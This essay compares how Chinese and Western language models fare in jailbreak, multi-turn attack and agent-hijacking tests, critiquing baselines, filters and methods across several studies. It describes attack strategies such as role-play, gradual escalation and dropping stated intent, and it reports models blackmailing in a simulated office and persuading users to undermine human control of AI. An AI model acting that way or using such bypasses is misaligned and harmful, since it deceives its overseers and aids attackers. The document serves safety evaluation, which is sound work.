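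Attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 least often, in 0.5% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model, most often, in 8.5%. Every Chinese model in the competition resisted these attacks better than Gemini.

These percentages are much lower than CAISI's because Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including attackers' failed drafts. In most scenarios, an attack also had to be concealed from the user to count. Participants chose which models to attack, though they saw only made-up names, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. The ranking is therefore less exact than a laboratory comparison, but it does show that American agents are not always safer than Chinese ones.

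Jailbreak tests show a similar spread. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models' resistance to three kinds of jailbreak from 0 to 100. DeepSeek R1 scored 52, while the larger gpt-oss model scored 92, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 90. This agrees with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek was well behind the American leaders, and makes it more plausible that gpt-oss also did well in CAISI's test.

But GPT-4o scored 51, no better than R1, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 99, above every American model listed. Qwen3.5 is much newer than R1, so part of its lead over that model may reflect progress. But Qwen3.5 also outscored gpt-oss and GPT-5, so although the results on these attacks justify a warning about R1, they are harder to reconcile with a general claim that Chinese models refuse less.

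## Results when Chinese and Western open-weight models face the same attacks

Hartford complained that CAISI had left out Llama and Mistral. In November 2025, soon after his essay appeared, Cisco published a study by Chang and colleagues that included both. It is close to the comparison on which the dispute depends, because the researchers ran the same attacks on eight open-weight models (three from China, four from the United States and one from France) and had the same judge score the answers.

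### Cisco's test of eight models

Chang and colleagues used Cisco's commercial testing product with black-box access, meaning they could send messages to a model and read its replies but knew nothing about its inner workings or guardrails. In the single-turn part, each model received 1,024 prompts without follow-up, picked at random from a private Cisco collection.

In the multi-turn part, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, acted as the attacker in conversations of about five to ten turns, adapting its messages to the replies. For each of 96 harmful aims, such as spreading misinformation, it tried five strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation achieved the attacker's aim.

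| Model | Developer | Country | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | France | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | US | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | China | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | China | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | China | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | US | 6.35% | 39.66% |
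| Gemma-3-1B | Google | US | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Under each of the five multi-turn strategies, attacks succeeded in at least 71% of conversations with Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and in at most 61% with Phi-4, GLM, gpt-oss and Gemma. The more vulnerable group contains two Chinese models (Qwen and DeepSeek) and two Western ones (Mistral and Llama). The overall results for Llama and Qwen differed by less than one percentage point.

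Cisco's January 2025 test did not show whether DeepSeek or Llama would better resist a milder attack. The single prompts in the later study were much milder. DeepSeek v3.1 failed on 185 of the 1,024 and Llama 3.3 on 171, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models are newer than the ones Cisco tested in January, but the American one again did about as badly as the Chinese one.

The number of conversations in the multi-turn part is unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 "across all models", which would be about 62 per model and a dozen per strategy. But Mistral's rate of 94.78% for one strategy can't come from a dozen conversations. The figure may be 499 for each model, since 96 aims and five strategies make 480 combinations. The margin of error would then be about four points either way, compared with about twelve for 62 conversations. Even with the smaller number,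 chance is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap between DeepSeek, the best model in the weaker cluster, and Phi-4, the worst in the stronger one.

### Averages by country

Chang and colleagues did not average their results by country. Readers can calculate those averages from the paper's table, but the comparison depends heavily on which models they include.

| Group | Number of models | Average single-turn ASR | Average multi-turn ASR |
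|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3 | 12.7% | 71.4% |
| Western | 5 | 13.3% | 59.9% |
| Western without Gemma | 4 | 12.8% | 68.4% |
| American only | 4 | 11.2% | 51.7% |

In Cisco's tests, the Chinese and Western models did almost equally well on single prompts. In longer conversations the Chinese average was 11.5 points worse, but the gap shrinks to three points if Gemma is excluded. The version of Gemma tested has only one billion parameters, while DeepSeek v3.1 has several hundred billion. A model as small as Gemma may fail to complete a harmful task because it loses track of the conversation, rather than because it has learned to decline.

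A comparison of Chinese and American models could just as reasonably leave out Mistral, which is French, and the gap then grows to almost 20 points. The three defensible choices give gaps of 3, 11.5 and almost 20 points, all much smaller than the spread within each group. The best and worst Chinese models were 38 points apart, and the best and worst Western models were 67 apart.

The averages prove little about the effect of nationality, because three models picked at random from the eight would do as badly as the three Chinese models, or worse, about a third of the time. Of the 56 possible groups of three, 18 have an average multi-turn ASR at least as high as that of the Chinese group.

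More prompts would measure each model more precisely, but there would still be only three Chinese models, all picked by hand by Cisco. The models also differ in age and size. Mistral Large-2, which ranked last, dates from July 2024, over a year before gpt-oss. Estimating the effect of nationality would require many models from each country, matched for size and release date.

The study is strong evidence against the claim that Chinese open-weight models are uniquely vulnerable, because multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against Mistral and Llama than against any Chinese model tested. It can't rule out a moderate average difference between Chinese and Western models in either direction.

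### The developer's priorities

Chang and colleagues attribute their results to developers' different priorities. In their view, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba focus on making models capable and leave the businesses that deploy them to add protection. Meta tells developers that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral states that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, put more work into safety before release. This third position in the dispute explains why an American, a French and a Chinese company took the bottom three places.

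The explanation is plausible, but Chang and colleagues inferred it from their test results and the developers' technical reports together. Someone who already knows that Llama did badly will probably notice the sentence in which Meta passes responsibility to others. A fairer test would first sort developers by their priorities and then predict how their next models would do.

The paper has enough data for a rough version of such a test, though this one is also after the fact. According to Chang and colleagues, the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security. Those three developers' models have an average multi-turn attack success rate of 86.2%, compared with 51.0% for the other five. This 35-point gap is about three times the gap between the Chinese and Western groups.

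Llama doesn't fit this division. Meta described steps to make malicious fine-tuning (further training that removes a model's refusals) less likely, yet attacks on its model succeeded 87% of the time. Grouping Meta with Mistral and Alibaba means relying on its remark about the driver's seat and ignoring its safety measures. An explanation is hard to refute if it can use whichever document fits the result.

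Gemma is a poor example of the opposite type. Chang and colleagues praise it because its multi-turn rate was only about ten points above its single-turn rate, but a small gap doesn't make a model safe. A model that failed on 90% of single prompts and 92% of conversations would have a gap of only two points. On single prompts, Gemma did worse than Qwen, which they treat as a model that neglects safety. OpenAI's gpt-oss supports the explanation much better because it had low rates in both parts of the test.

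Cisco sells protection, so it also benefits if people believe that developers leave protection to their customers. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's explanation and its alarming tone. But Cisco has no obvious reason to favour one country, because a company that uses Llama is as good a customer as one that uses Qwen.

Even if the explanation is right, nationality might still help predict how safe a model is. Two of the three Chinese developers published technical reports that didn't cover safety, compared with one of the five Western developers. If Chinese companies put capability first more often, their models will resist attacks less well on average, but a Chinese company that worked harder on safety would get better results. Z.ai may be an example. It tested GLM-4.5 on safety benchmarks and admitted "room for improvement" in some categories, and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air resisted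 attacks in conversation better than Microsoft's Phi-4 and far better than Llama.

### Nvidia's Nemotron beside DeepSeek and Kimi

By the summer of 2026, developers had replaced most of the models in Cisco's study. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares three newer open-weight models, two Chinese and one American, with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model that serves as the baseline. Ubicloud, a cloud computing provider, commissioned the study from a company called Superagent and published it.

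Superagent scored each model from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models, on five qualities: refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, resistance to hijacking, protection of secrets, and faithfulness to source material. The first round used well-known public tests. In the second round, an AI agent powered by Z.ai's GLM-5.2 invented new attacks on each of the four models, changed its approach when an attack failed, and made about a dozen attempts for each quality. A failure counted only if it happened again on a second run and passed a review for false alarms.

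| Model | Weights | Country | Public tests | Adaptive attacks | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | US | 94.95 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | China | 93.77 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open | US | 93.55 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | China | 78.90 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

Nemotron and Kimi scored almost the same on the public tests, both within 1.5 points of Claude. Under adaptive attack, all three open-weight models lost between 35 and 44 points, while Claude lost five. Nemotron, the American open-weight model, ended up between the two Chinese models, Kimi and DeepSeek, so leaving it out of the table could make the large drop look specific to Chinese models.

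Nemotron was more vulnerable than DeepSeek to hijacking but less vulnerable to jailbreaks. Hijacking attempts succeeded 11 times out of 12 against Nemotron, compared with 9 out of 15 against Kimi and 5 out of 12 against DeepSeek. Jailbreaks succeeded twice in 12 attempts against Nemotron, five times against Kimi and nine times against DeepSeek. A company might therefore do better with DeepSeek than Nemotron for an agent that reads its email, but prefer Nemotron for a public chatbot.

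Superagent also examined the reasoning that these models write before they answer, which many services show to users or store. In one test, the Chinese model DeepSeek gave a harmless status message as its visible answer, but its reasoning contained the secret it had been told to protect. Nemotron, an American model, refused to answer a forbidden chemistry question after working through the problem in its reasoning. The public tests score only the answer, so they would count both responses as safe.

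The samples are so small that one extra failure changes a score for a single quality by about eight points, and Ubicloud warns that a second run would produce different attacks and different counts. Chance could easily explain why Nemotron failed four more times than Kimi. DeepSeek's last place is more reliable because it also came last on the larger public tests, where it refused 70.5% of HarmBench requests and the others refused at least 96%. That evidence does not extend to Kimi.

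Superagent and Ubicloud recommend purpose-built guardrails for open-weight models and suggest building them as a next step, so they have a commercial interest in finding a large gap between public scores and real safety. They also disclose that Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, helped them conduct and write the study, which ranked Opus 4.8 first. Neither fact gives them a reason to prefer Nemotron to Kimi. However, they tested DeepSeek and Kimi through the developers' services in China and Nemotron through an American host. Superagent tried to account for this difference by giving a model no credit when the provider's filter blocked a request.

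### Two academic comparisons

The closest match between Chinese and Western models comes from *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The lead institution was the AI institute of China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, so an anti-Chinese motive seems unlikely. The researchers combined 320 requests for malicious software with 11 jailbreak methods and tried the resulting 3,520 prompts on 29 models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 4, for complete and working malicious code. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 were also among the 29 models, so each helped to grade its own answers.

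DeepSeek-R1 had an average score of 2.45 and Mistral Large 2.40, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 2.07 and Llama 3.3 scored 2.04. Each of these Chinese models thus did almost exactly as badly as a Western one. Refusal rates were also similar within each pair. R1 refused 34% of the prompts and Mistral 30%, while Qwen refused 38% and Llama 40%. Cisco later tested the same Mistral and Llama models, and Mistral did somewhat worse in both studies.

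Other results in the same table weaken the developer explanation. Meta's older programming model, CodeLlama-70B, refused 77% of the prompts and scored 0.46, far better than Llama 3.3 from the same company. DeepSeek's models also varied, from 1.54 for one of its programming models to 2.45 for R1. Either these companies changed their priorities from one model to the next, or a company's general priorities predict a particular model's behavior less well than Chang and colleagues assume.

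At first sight, *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite of what the Chinese researchers found. It tested five kinds of attack on 50 HarmBench requests and counted an answer as a success only if it gave nearly complete instructions. Averaged over the five attacks, Qwen3-8B had the highest attack success rate, at 62.5%, followed by Llama 3.1-70B at 45.8%, gpt-oss-20b at 39.5% and gpt-oss-120b at 31.2%.

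Qwen, however, was the only Chinese model of the four and by far the smallest, with eight billion parameters against 20 to 120 billion for the others, so it is impossible to tell whether it came last because of its size, its developer or its country. The larger gpt-oss model also acted as the main judge, so it graded its own answers. The comparison between the American models is more informative, since Llama did worse than the smaller gpt-oss model despite being more than three times its size. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that when models come from different families, how developers train them to refuse matters more than their size. That agrees with the third position, but their test is not designed to compare countries.

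### Newer Qwen, GLM and Kimi models

Alibaba's latest models have improved so much that Cisco's description of the company may already be out of date. *aiXamine*, in which Qwen3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than gpt-oss and GPT-5, also covers several other Western open-weight models. The table below gives its scores for jailbreak resistance, a broader group of safety tests, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Models score higher on OR-Bench when they answer more of these requests.

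| Model | Country | Jailbreak resistance | General safety | Harmless requests (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | China | 99.5 | 85.6 | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 91.9 | 98.2 | 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | 87.7 | 97.5 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 4-31B | US | 73.6 | 97.4 | 61.0 |
| Phi-4 | US | 56.8 | 99.0 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 51.8 | 97.4 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | US | 47.8 | 94.1 | 95.0 |

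Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, ranks first for resistance to jailbreaks, and another Chinese model ranks second to last, just above Llama. The order is quite different for general safety, where Qwen3.5 ranks last. It scored almost perfectly on seven of the nine general safety tests but only 42 and 31 on the other two. Someone could therefore present Qwen3.5 as either the safest or the least safe of these models by citing only one of the two rankings.

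The last column supports the idea that the developers made different choices. The models that resist jailbreaks best also refuse harmless requests most often, while Llama, which resists worst, answers nearly all of them. Meta seems to have accepted more jailbreaks in exchange for fewer refusals of harmless requests, while OpenAI and Alibaba seem to have accepted more refusals to prevent jailbreaks. Size matters less, at least in the Qwen3.5 family, where the four-billion-parameter version scored 98.6 for jailbreak resistance, within a point of the version almost seven times as large.

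Qwen3.5's nearly perfect score may overstate how well it would resist an unfamiliar attack, because the jailbreak tests in *aiXamine* are public and one of them draws on AdvBench, the older list of harmful requests. Failure First's *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (2026), which was not peer reviewed, reports that an earlier model, Qwen3-8B, refused 84.7% of AdvBench's requests but complied with 98.3% of attacks from families that appear in no public collection. If that holds for Qwen3.5 as well, Alibaba has learned to pass the usual tests without making its model generally safe, which Western developers could also do.

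Qwen3.5 also did much better than another Chinese family, Z.ai's GLM, in two other tests. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a South Korean model, used 224 hostile Korean prompts, most of them conversations with several turns. Attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Qwen3.5 and 66.1% against GLM-5.1. *Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, from the security company F5, reports that the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 81.13 and GLM-5.2 scored 46.58 on F5's index for July 2026, where a higher score is safer.

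In Cisco's study the order was reversed, with GLM at 48% and Qwen at 86%. The tests differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the two companies' models had swapped places in less than a year. Moonshot's models also changed quickly. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 18% of the time against Kimi K2, 0.73% against its successor K2.5, and 45.33% against a version of DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi did worse in other tests, including Superagent's adaptive attacks on K2.6, so the 0.73% is best read as an improvement against one set of jailbreaks.

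These reversals weaken the developer explanation but don't refute it, since a company can change its priorities. A buyer can't assume that the next Qwen will be as resistant as Qwen3.5, or that the next GLM will be as vulnerable as GLM-5.2. F5 concludes that neither the provider nor the model family reliably predicts a model's resistance. Failure First holds that the provider explains more of the variation in ASR than a model's size or design does. Both can be right, because the provider could be a poor predictor but still a better one than size or design. Failure First sorts providers into three groups, from most to least restrictive, and each group contains at least one Chinese company and at least one American one.

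Very few published tests compare the current Kimi or Qwen models with gpt-oss, Llama 4 or a recent Mistral model. *aiXamine* has Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss, but its ranking of the 20 best models includes no Kimi, Llama 4 or Mistral model. Superagent tested Kimi, but the only Western open-weight model it tested was Nemotron. The pilot study in the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* tested 27 models, including Kimi, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, using direct requests for help with terrorism and no jailbreaks. It names only the three safest: Claude, the Emirati model Falcon3 and, close behind them, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. It therefore doesn't show how Kimi compared with Llama.

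CL Security Labs publishes one of the few tables that cover all the relevant model families, on its own website and without peer review. It reports that attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5 in 1.9% of cases, Kimi K2.5 in 4.1%, gpt-oss-120b in 9.0%, Mistral Small in 13.2% and Llama 4 Maverick in 19.7%. The original Kimi K2 was at 18.5%, close to Llama 4, and DeepSeek V3.1 was slightly worse than both. The number of attacks varied by model (434 for Kimi K2.5 but only 142 for Llama 4), so the ranking is weak evidence. If it is roughly right, the newest Chinese models are safer than several Western ones.

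Cisco's public leaderboard may provide a broader comparison. It lists more than 100 models, including Kimi K2.5, GLM 5, both gpt-oss models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. Cisco tests them with the same five multi-turn strategies it used in its study of eight models. The leaderboard has several Qwen3 models but not yet Qwen3.5, the Chinese family with the best results elsewhere.

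## Which Western models serve as the baseline

Few tests compare the newest Chinese models with gpt-oss, Llama 4 or Mistral, so most people learn how safe the Chinese models are from comparisons with closed American ones. The same failure rate in a Chinese model can look ordinary or alarming depending on which models testers use as the baseline.

In many tests, the Chinese model is open-weight and the Western baseline is closed, so the two differ in more than nationality. A developer can patch a closed model after someone finds a jailbreak, so later tests may use a stricter version than earlier ones.

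Closed models often have filters, but whether a model is filtered is separate from whether it is closed. Moonshot runs a filter around Kimi on its own service, and CAISI has tested American closed models with their filters switched off. A comparison can therefore be between closed and open models, between filtered and unfiltered ones, or both at once.

Size and release date matter too, as they did in Cisco's test of eight open-weight models. Developers may have trained a newer model to resist jailbreaks that nobody knew about when an older one came out.

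### How CAISI set up its test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. For the tests of safeguards and agent security, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with four closed American models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8) and two Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6).

The American models ran with their public filters on, including any classifiers for particular subjects, while the Chinese models ran from downloaded weights with no filters added.

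CAISI's 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, but its 2026 safeguard tests list no American open-weight model. Those tests compared closed, filtered American models with open-weight, unfiltered Chinese ones. If the American models refuse more, the reason could be better training, the filters or both, and more testing of the same seven models would not show which.

CAISI doesn't explain why it left out gpt-oss, which it could have run on its own servers, as it did GLM-5.2. It may have thought the model too old, since OpenAI had released it ten months before GLM-5.2. That would be a reasonable worry, because the age gap would have favoured Z.ai, but CAISI could have included gpt-oss and mentioned its age.

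CAISI tested ability using versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Sending its harmful requests to those same versions would have been another way to separate the effects of training from those of filters, because it would have shown how much the models refuse on their own.

The comparison is fairer on ability and release date. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion on its narrower cyber tasks. The safeguard tests included Opus 4.6, so CAISI had at least one American baseline of similar ability and age.

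### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it didn't

CAISI called the results "mixed". GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker would often have got less help by using one than by asking directly.

GLM-5.2 did even better against agent hijacking, where none of the attacks in CAISI's final test succeeded. CAISI collected 31 public attacks and picked the most effective one for each combination of model, malicious task and document type. It used a separate set of examples to pick them, so that the final test was new.

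CAISI then used an automated system to devise attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

CAISI concludes from these results that GLM-5.2 is probably harder to hijack than "other open weight models", but the only other open-weight models it lists are Chinese. The evidence supports only the narrower claim in the assessment's opening summary, that GLM-5.2 appears more robust than other Chinese models CAISI has evaluated.

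In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted against Z.ai as much as a correct one.

GLM-5.2 did worst on exploit development. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to build an attack on a vulnerable version of the software that runs web pages in Chrome. GLM-5.2 could send up to 300 messages per task, and it never refused.

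GLM-5.2 ran without filters, so its refusals of malicious cyber requests must have come from its weights, which reflects well on Z.ai's training. In biology, filters could account for much of the American models' lead.

### SaferAI's finding of no refusals

The findings of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, seem at first to contradict CAISI's. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

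CAISI gave each of its 30 cyber requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, while SaferAI set offensive tasks. Someone hired to test a bank's defences might ask a model for exactly the same offensive work as a criminal, so a task that doesn't mention a crime gives the model much less reason to refuse.

CAISI's exploit tasks were of this kind, and the two organisations agree completely on them. GLM-5.2 appears to refuse only when a user states a bad intention. This is a serious weakness because leaving out the intention takes no skill.

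The biology results are harder to reconcile. GLM-5.2 must have declined some of CAISI's questions, since it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but it declined none of SaferAI's. This is probably because SaferAI's dual-use tasks looked more like ordinary research, but The Next Web doesn't describe them in enough detail to check.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, behaved the same way. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks on computer networks, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model refused none of them.

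SaferAI's comparison with Opus 4.7 has the same limitation as CAISI's. Opus 4.7 is a closed model, and a host's filter may have produced some of its refusals. The comparison shows that a criminal would have found Opus 4.7 much less helpful than GLM-5.2, but not how an American open-weight model would have responded to the same tasks.

### What the favourable findings mean for the charge of bias

CAISI reported that public attacks never hijacked Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. It would be unlikely to have reported these results if it had set out to discredit every Chinese model. Neither result depends on a baseline, so an unusually weak comparison model cannot explain why GLM-5.2 did well.

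CAISI also took steps to help GLM-5.2 do well. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For the mathematics tests, it used instructions that Z.ai supplied, and the model's scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without them.

This is good evidence against the claim that CAISI decides its results in advance. In 2025, it found that a jailbroken DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests, and the contrast suggests that its tests can distinguish a more resistant Chinese model from a less resistant one.

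Hartford's complaint about missing models still holds, however. It applies more strongly to the 2026 assessment than to the 2025 evaluation he criticized, because the 2026 safeguard tests include no American open-weight models.

### Closed American models also differ from one another

CAISI took its American baselines from OpenAI and Anthropic in both years. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of 15 closed models, shows how much that choice can matter. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in total, using the same five multi-turn strategies as Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models.

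| Developer | Models or settings tested | Lowest multi-turn ASR | Highest multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 11.16% | 16.20% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 12.18% | 24.68% |
| Amazon | 3 | 7.89% | 30.85% |
| xAI | 2 | 43.47% | 88.30% |
| Google | 1 | 73.35% | 73.35% |

GPT-5.4 has the highest figure among OpenAI's models, Gemini 3 Pro among Google's, and Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning) among xAI's. All three are closed American models, and any of them could serve as "the Western baseline" in a headline.

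In Cisco's earlier study, DeepSeek v3.1 had a multi-turn attack success rate of 79.65%. That is 55 points higher than GPT-5.4's rate, six points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and nearly nine points lower than that of Grok without reasoning. These gaps are only illustrative, because Cisco ran the two studies about half a year apart and may have used different prompts. But an error of a few points would not explain why DeepSeek looks dangerous compared with GPT-5.4 and fairly normal compared with Gemini 3 Pro or Grok.

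Google and xAI were exceptions. Half of the 15 models had a multi-turn attack success rate of 16.2% or less, and 12 had a lower rate than gpt-oss-20b did in the earlier study. A critic of CAISI can fairly call some closed American models about as weak as DeepSeek, but not most of them.

The baseline also depends on the models' settings. When Cisco switched on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the model's multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. A tester who compared a Chinese model with "Grok 4.1 Fast" could move the baseline by about 45 points by changing this setting, and readers wouldn't know if the tester didn't report it.

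Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 about twice as often as against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, where about 12% succeeded. Perhaps the smaller models were worse at following a long harmful conversation, or OpenAI trained them differently. A tester who chose Mini as the baseline to save money would have set a harder standard than one who chose GPT-5.4.

The type of test can also change how models rank. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted multi-turn attacks best of all 15 models, but failed on 34% of single prompts, compared with 2.74% for GPT-5.4. *A Safety Report*, from Fudan University and partner institutions, ranked Gemini 3 Pro second on standard safety benchmarks, with an average safe rate of 88%. The same model came second to last in Cisco's tests of longer conversations.

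Conley and Chang say that their results describe models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might have. This makes their study a better guide to the effects of training than CAISI's, though Cisco accessed the models through their developers' services and could not rule out filtering there. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that such protections reduce the risk without eliminating it (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*).

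An earlier comparison suggests that American developers also differ when tested with a method other than Cisco's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports HarmBench scores from a Stanford project, on a scale where 1 is the safest. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66, almost the same as Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.65. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.47, ahead of Grok-4 at 0.40.

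CAISI had a good reason to choose OpenAI and Anthropic, because they made the most capable models on its cyber tests. But they also made some of the hardest models to jailbreak. CAISI's results therefore show only that GLM-5.2 was laxer in biology than these two companies' models. The "American models" in its findings do not include Google's or xAI's.

### How much hosting changes Kimi K3

CAISI warned that the developers' own services might give different results, which leaves open how much a Chinese model's results would change with its filter on. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in two set-ups. He published the audit through Anzen Research, which describes itself as an independent auditor.

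In one set-up, Moonshot hosted the model with its filter and reasoning on. In the other, the American company Together hosted the official weights with no filter and with reasoning off. Agarwal gave both versions 250 requests that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that resemble them.

| Test of Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service, filter and reasoning on | Official weights, filter and reasoning off |
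|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4.0% |
| Blackmail in a simulated office | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the judge |
| Attempts to persuade a user to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |

Kimi K3 answered 2% of unsafe requests through its filtered service and 13.5% when run from the bare weights, a large difference for a criminal looking for help. But the filtered service also refused most harmless requests, which made it much less useful to ordinary users.

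Hosting could change how Kimi compares with an American model. In the blackmail test, GPT-4o misbehaved in 13 of 100 runs, more often than Kimi on Moonshot's service but less often than Kimi run from the bare weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never misbehaved, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 98% of runs. GPT-4o is more than two years older than Kimi K3, so an auditor who used it as the only baseline would have given Moonshot an easy comparison.

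The audit can't show how much of this the filter caused, because Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning setting together. Grok's results in Cisco's study show that reasoning alone can make a very large difference. A third run, with reasoning on and no filter, would have helped separate their effects.

The filter shows most clearly in biology. Agarwal asked 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to 93.1% of them, while the unfiltered model got 88.9% right. Empty answers can be counted without a judge, but a model can also return one because it used up its allowance on reasoning.

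Agarwal reports that a filter also blocked 757 of the same questions (59%) when he put them to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If filters behave similarly on CAISI's biology questions, they could explain much of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models. On Agarwal's questions, Kimi looked stricter than Claude when used through Moonshot's service, but far more willing to answer when its weights were run directly.

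Other Chinese services may not do as well. FAR.AI's jailbreaks of DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service succeeded nearly every time. Also, a filter that blocks a plain question about a virus may miss a disguised version of the same question.

The audit is small, has one named author, and is partly unfinished, with a blank limitations section. Its appendix describes the blackmail range of 22 to 26% as the difference between the two set-ups, but the main text gives 4% for Moonshot's service and attributes both higher figures to the unfiltered model. Agarwal says that all the logs are public, but also that they don't include Kimi's individual answers to the knowledge questions.

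These faults make the exact percentages unreliable. Still, an error in one table would not easily explain a drop in refusals of harmless requests from 70% to 4%. The audit gives CAISI's warning some support, and a larger team could repeat the experiment at little cost.

### The defence of frontier baselines

The best reason to compare Chinese models with the strongest closed ones is that equally capable models can do comparable harm. Suppose GLM-5.2 can help with an attack about as well as Opus 4.6. An attacker would have to get past Anthropic's safeguards to use Opus 4.6, but could download GLM-5.2 and run it without any filter. Comparing GLM-5.2 with a much weaker open-weight model would miss this risk, because the weaker model might refuse less often and still be less dangerous.

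This argument about risk is sound, but it depends on how close the Chinese models are to Western ones. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

UK AISI and CAISI later scored Kimi K3 at 32% on the same benchmark. Kimi did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The institutes switched off the American models' filters for this assessment, so the comparison of ability is fair. They also found that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, but they reported no refusal rates or equivalent finding for the American models.

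The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos, and that NIST put it about four months behind leading American systems. Irregular found a wider gap between GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

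Anthropic argued most directly for using frontier models as the baseline. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that Z.ai, unlike the developers of other frontier models, released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards.

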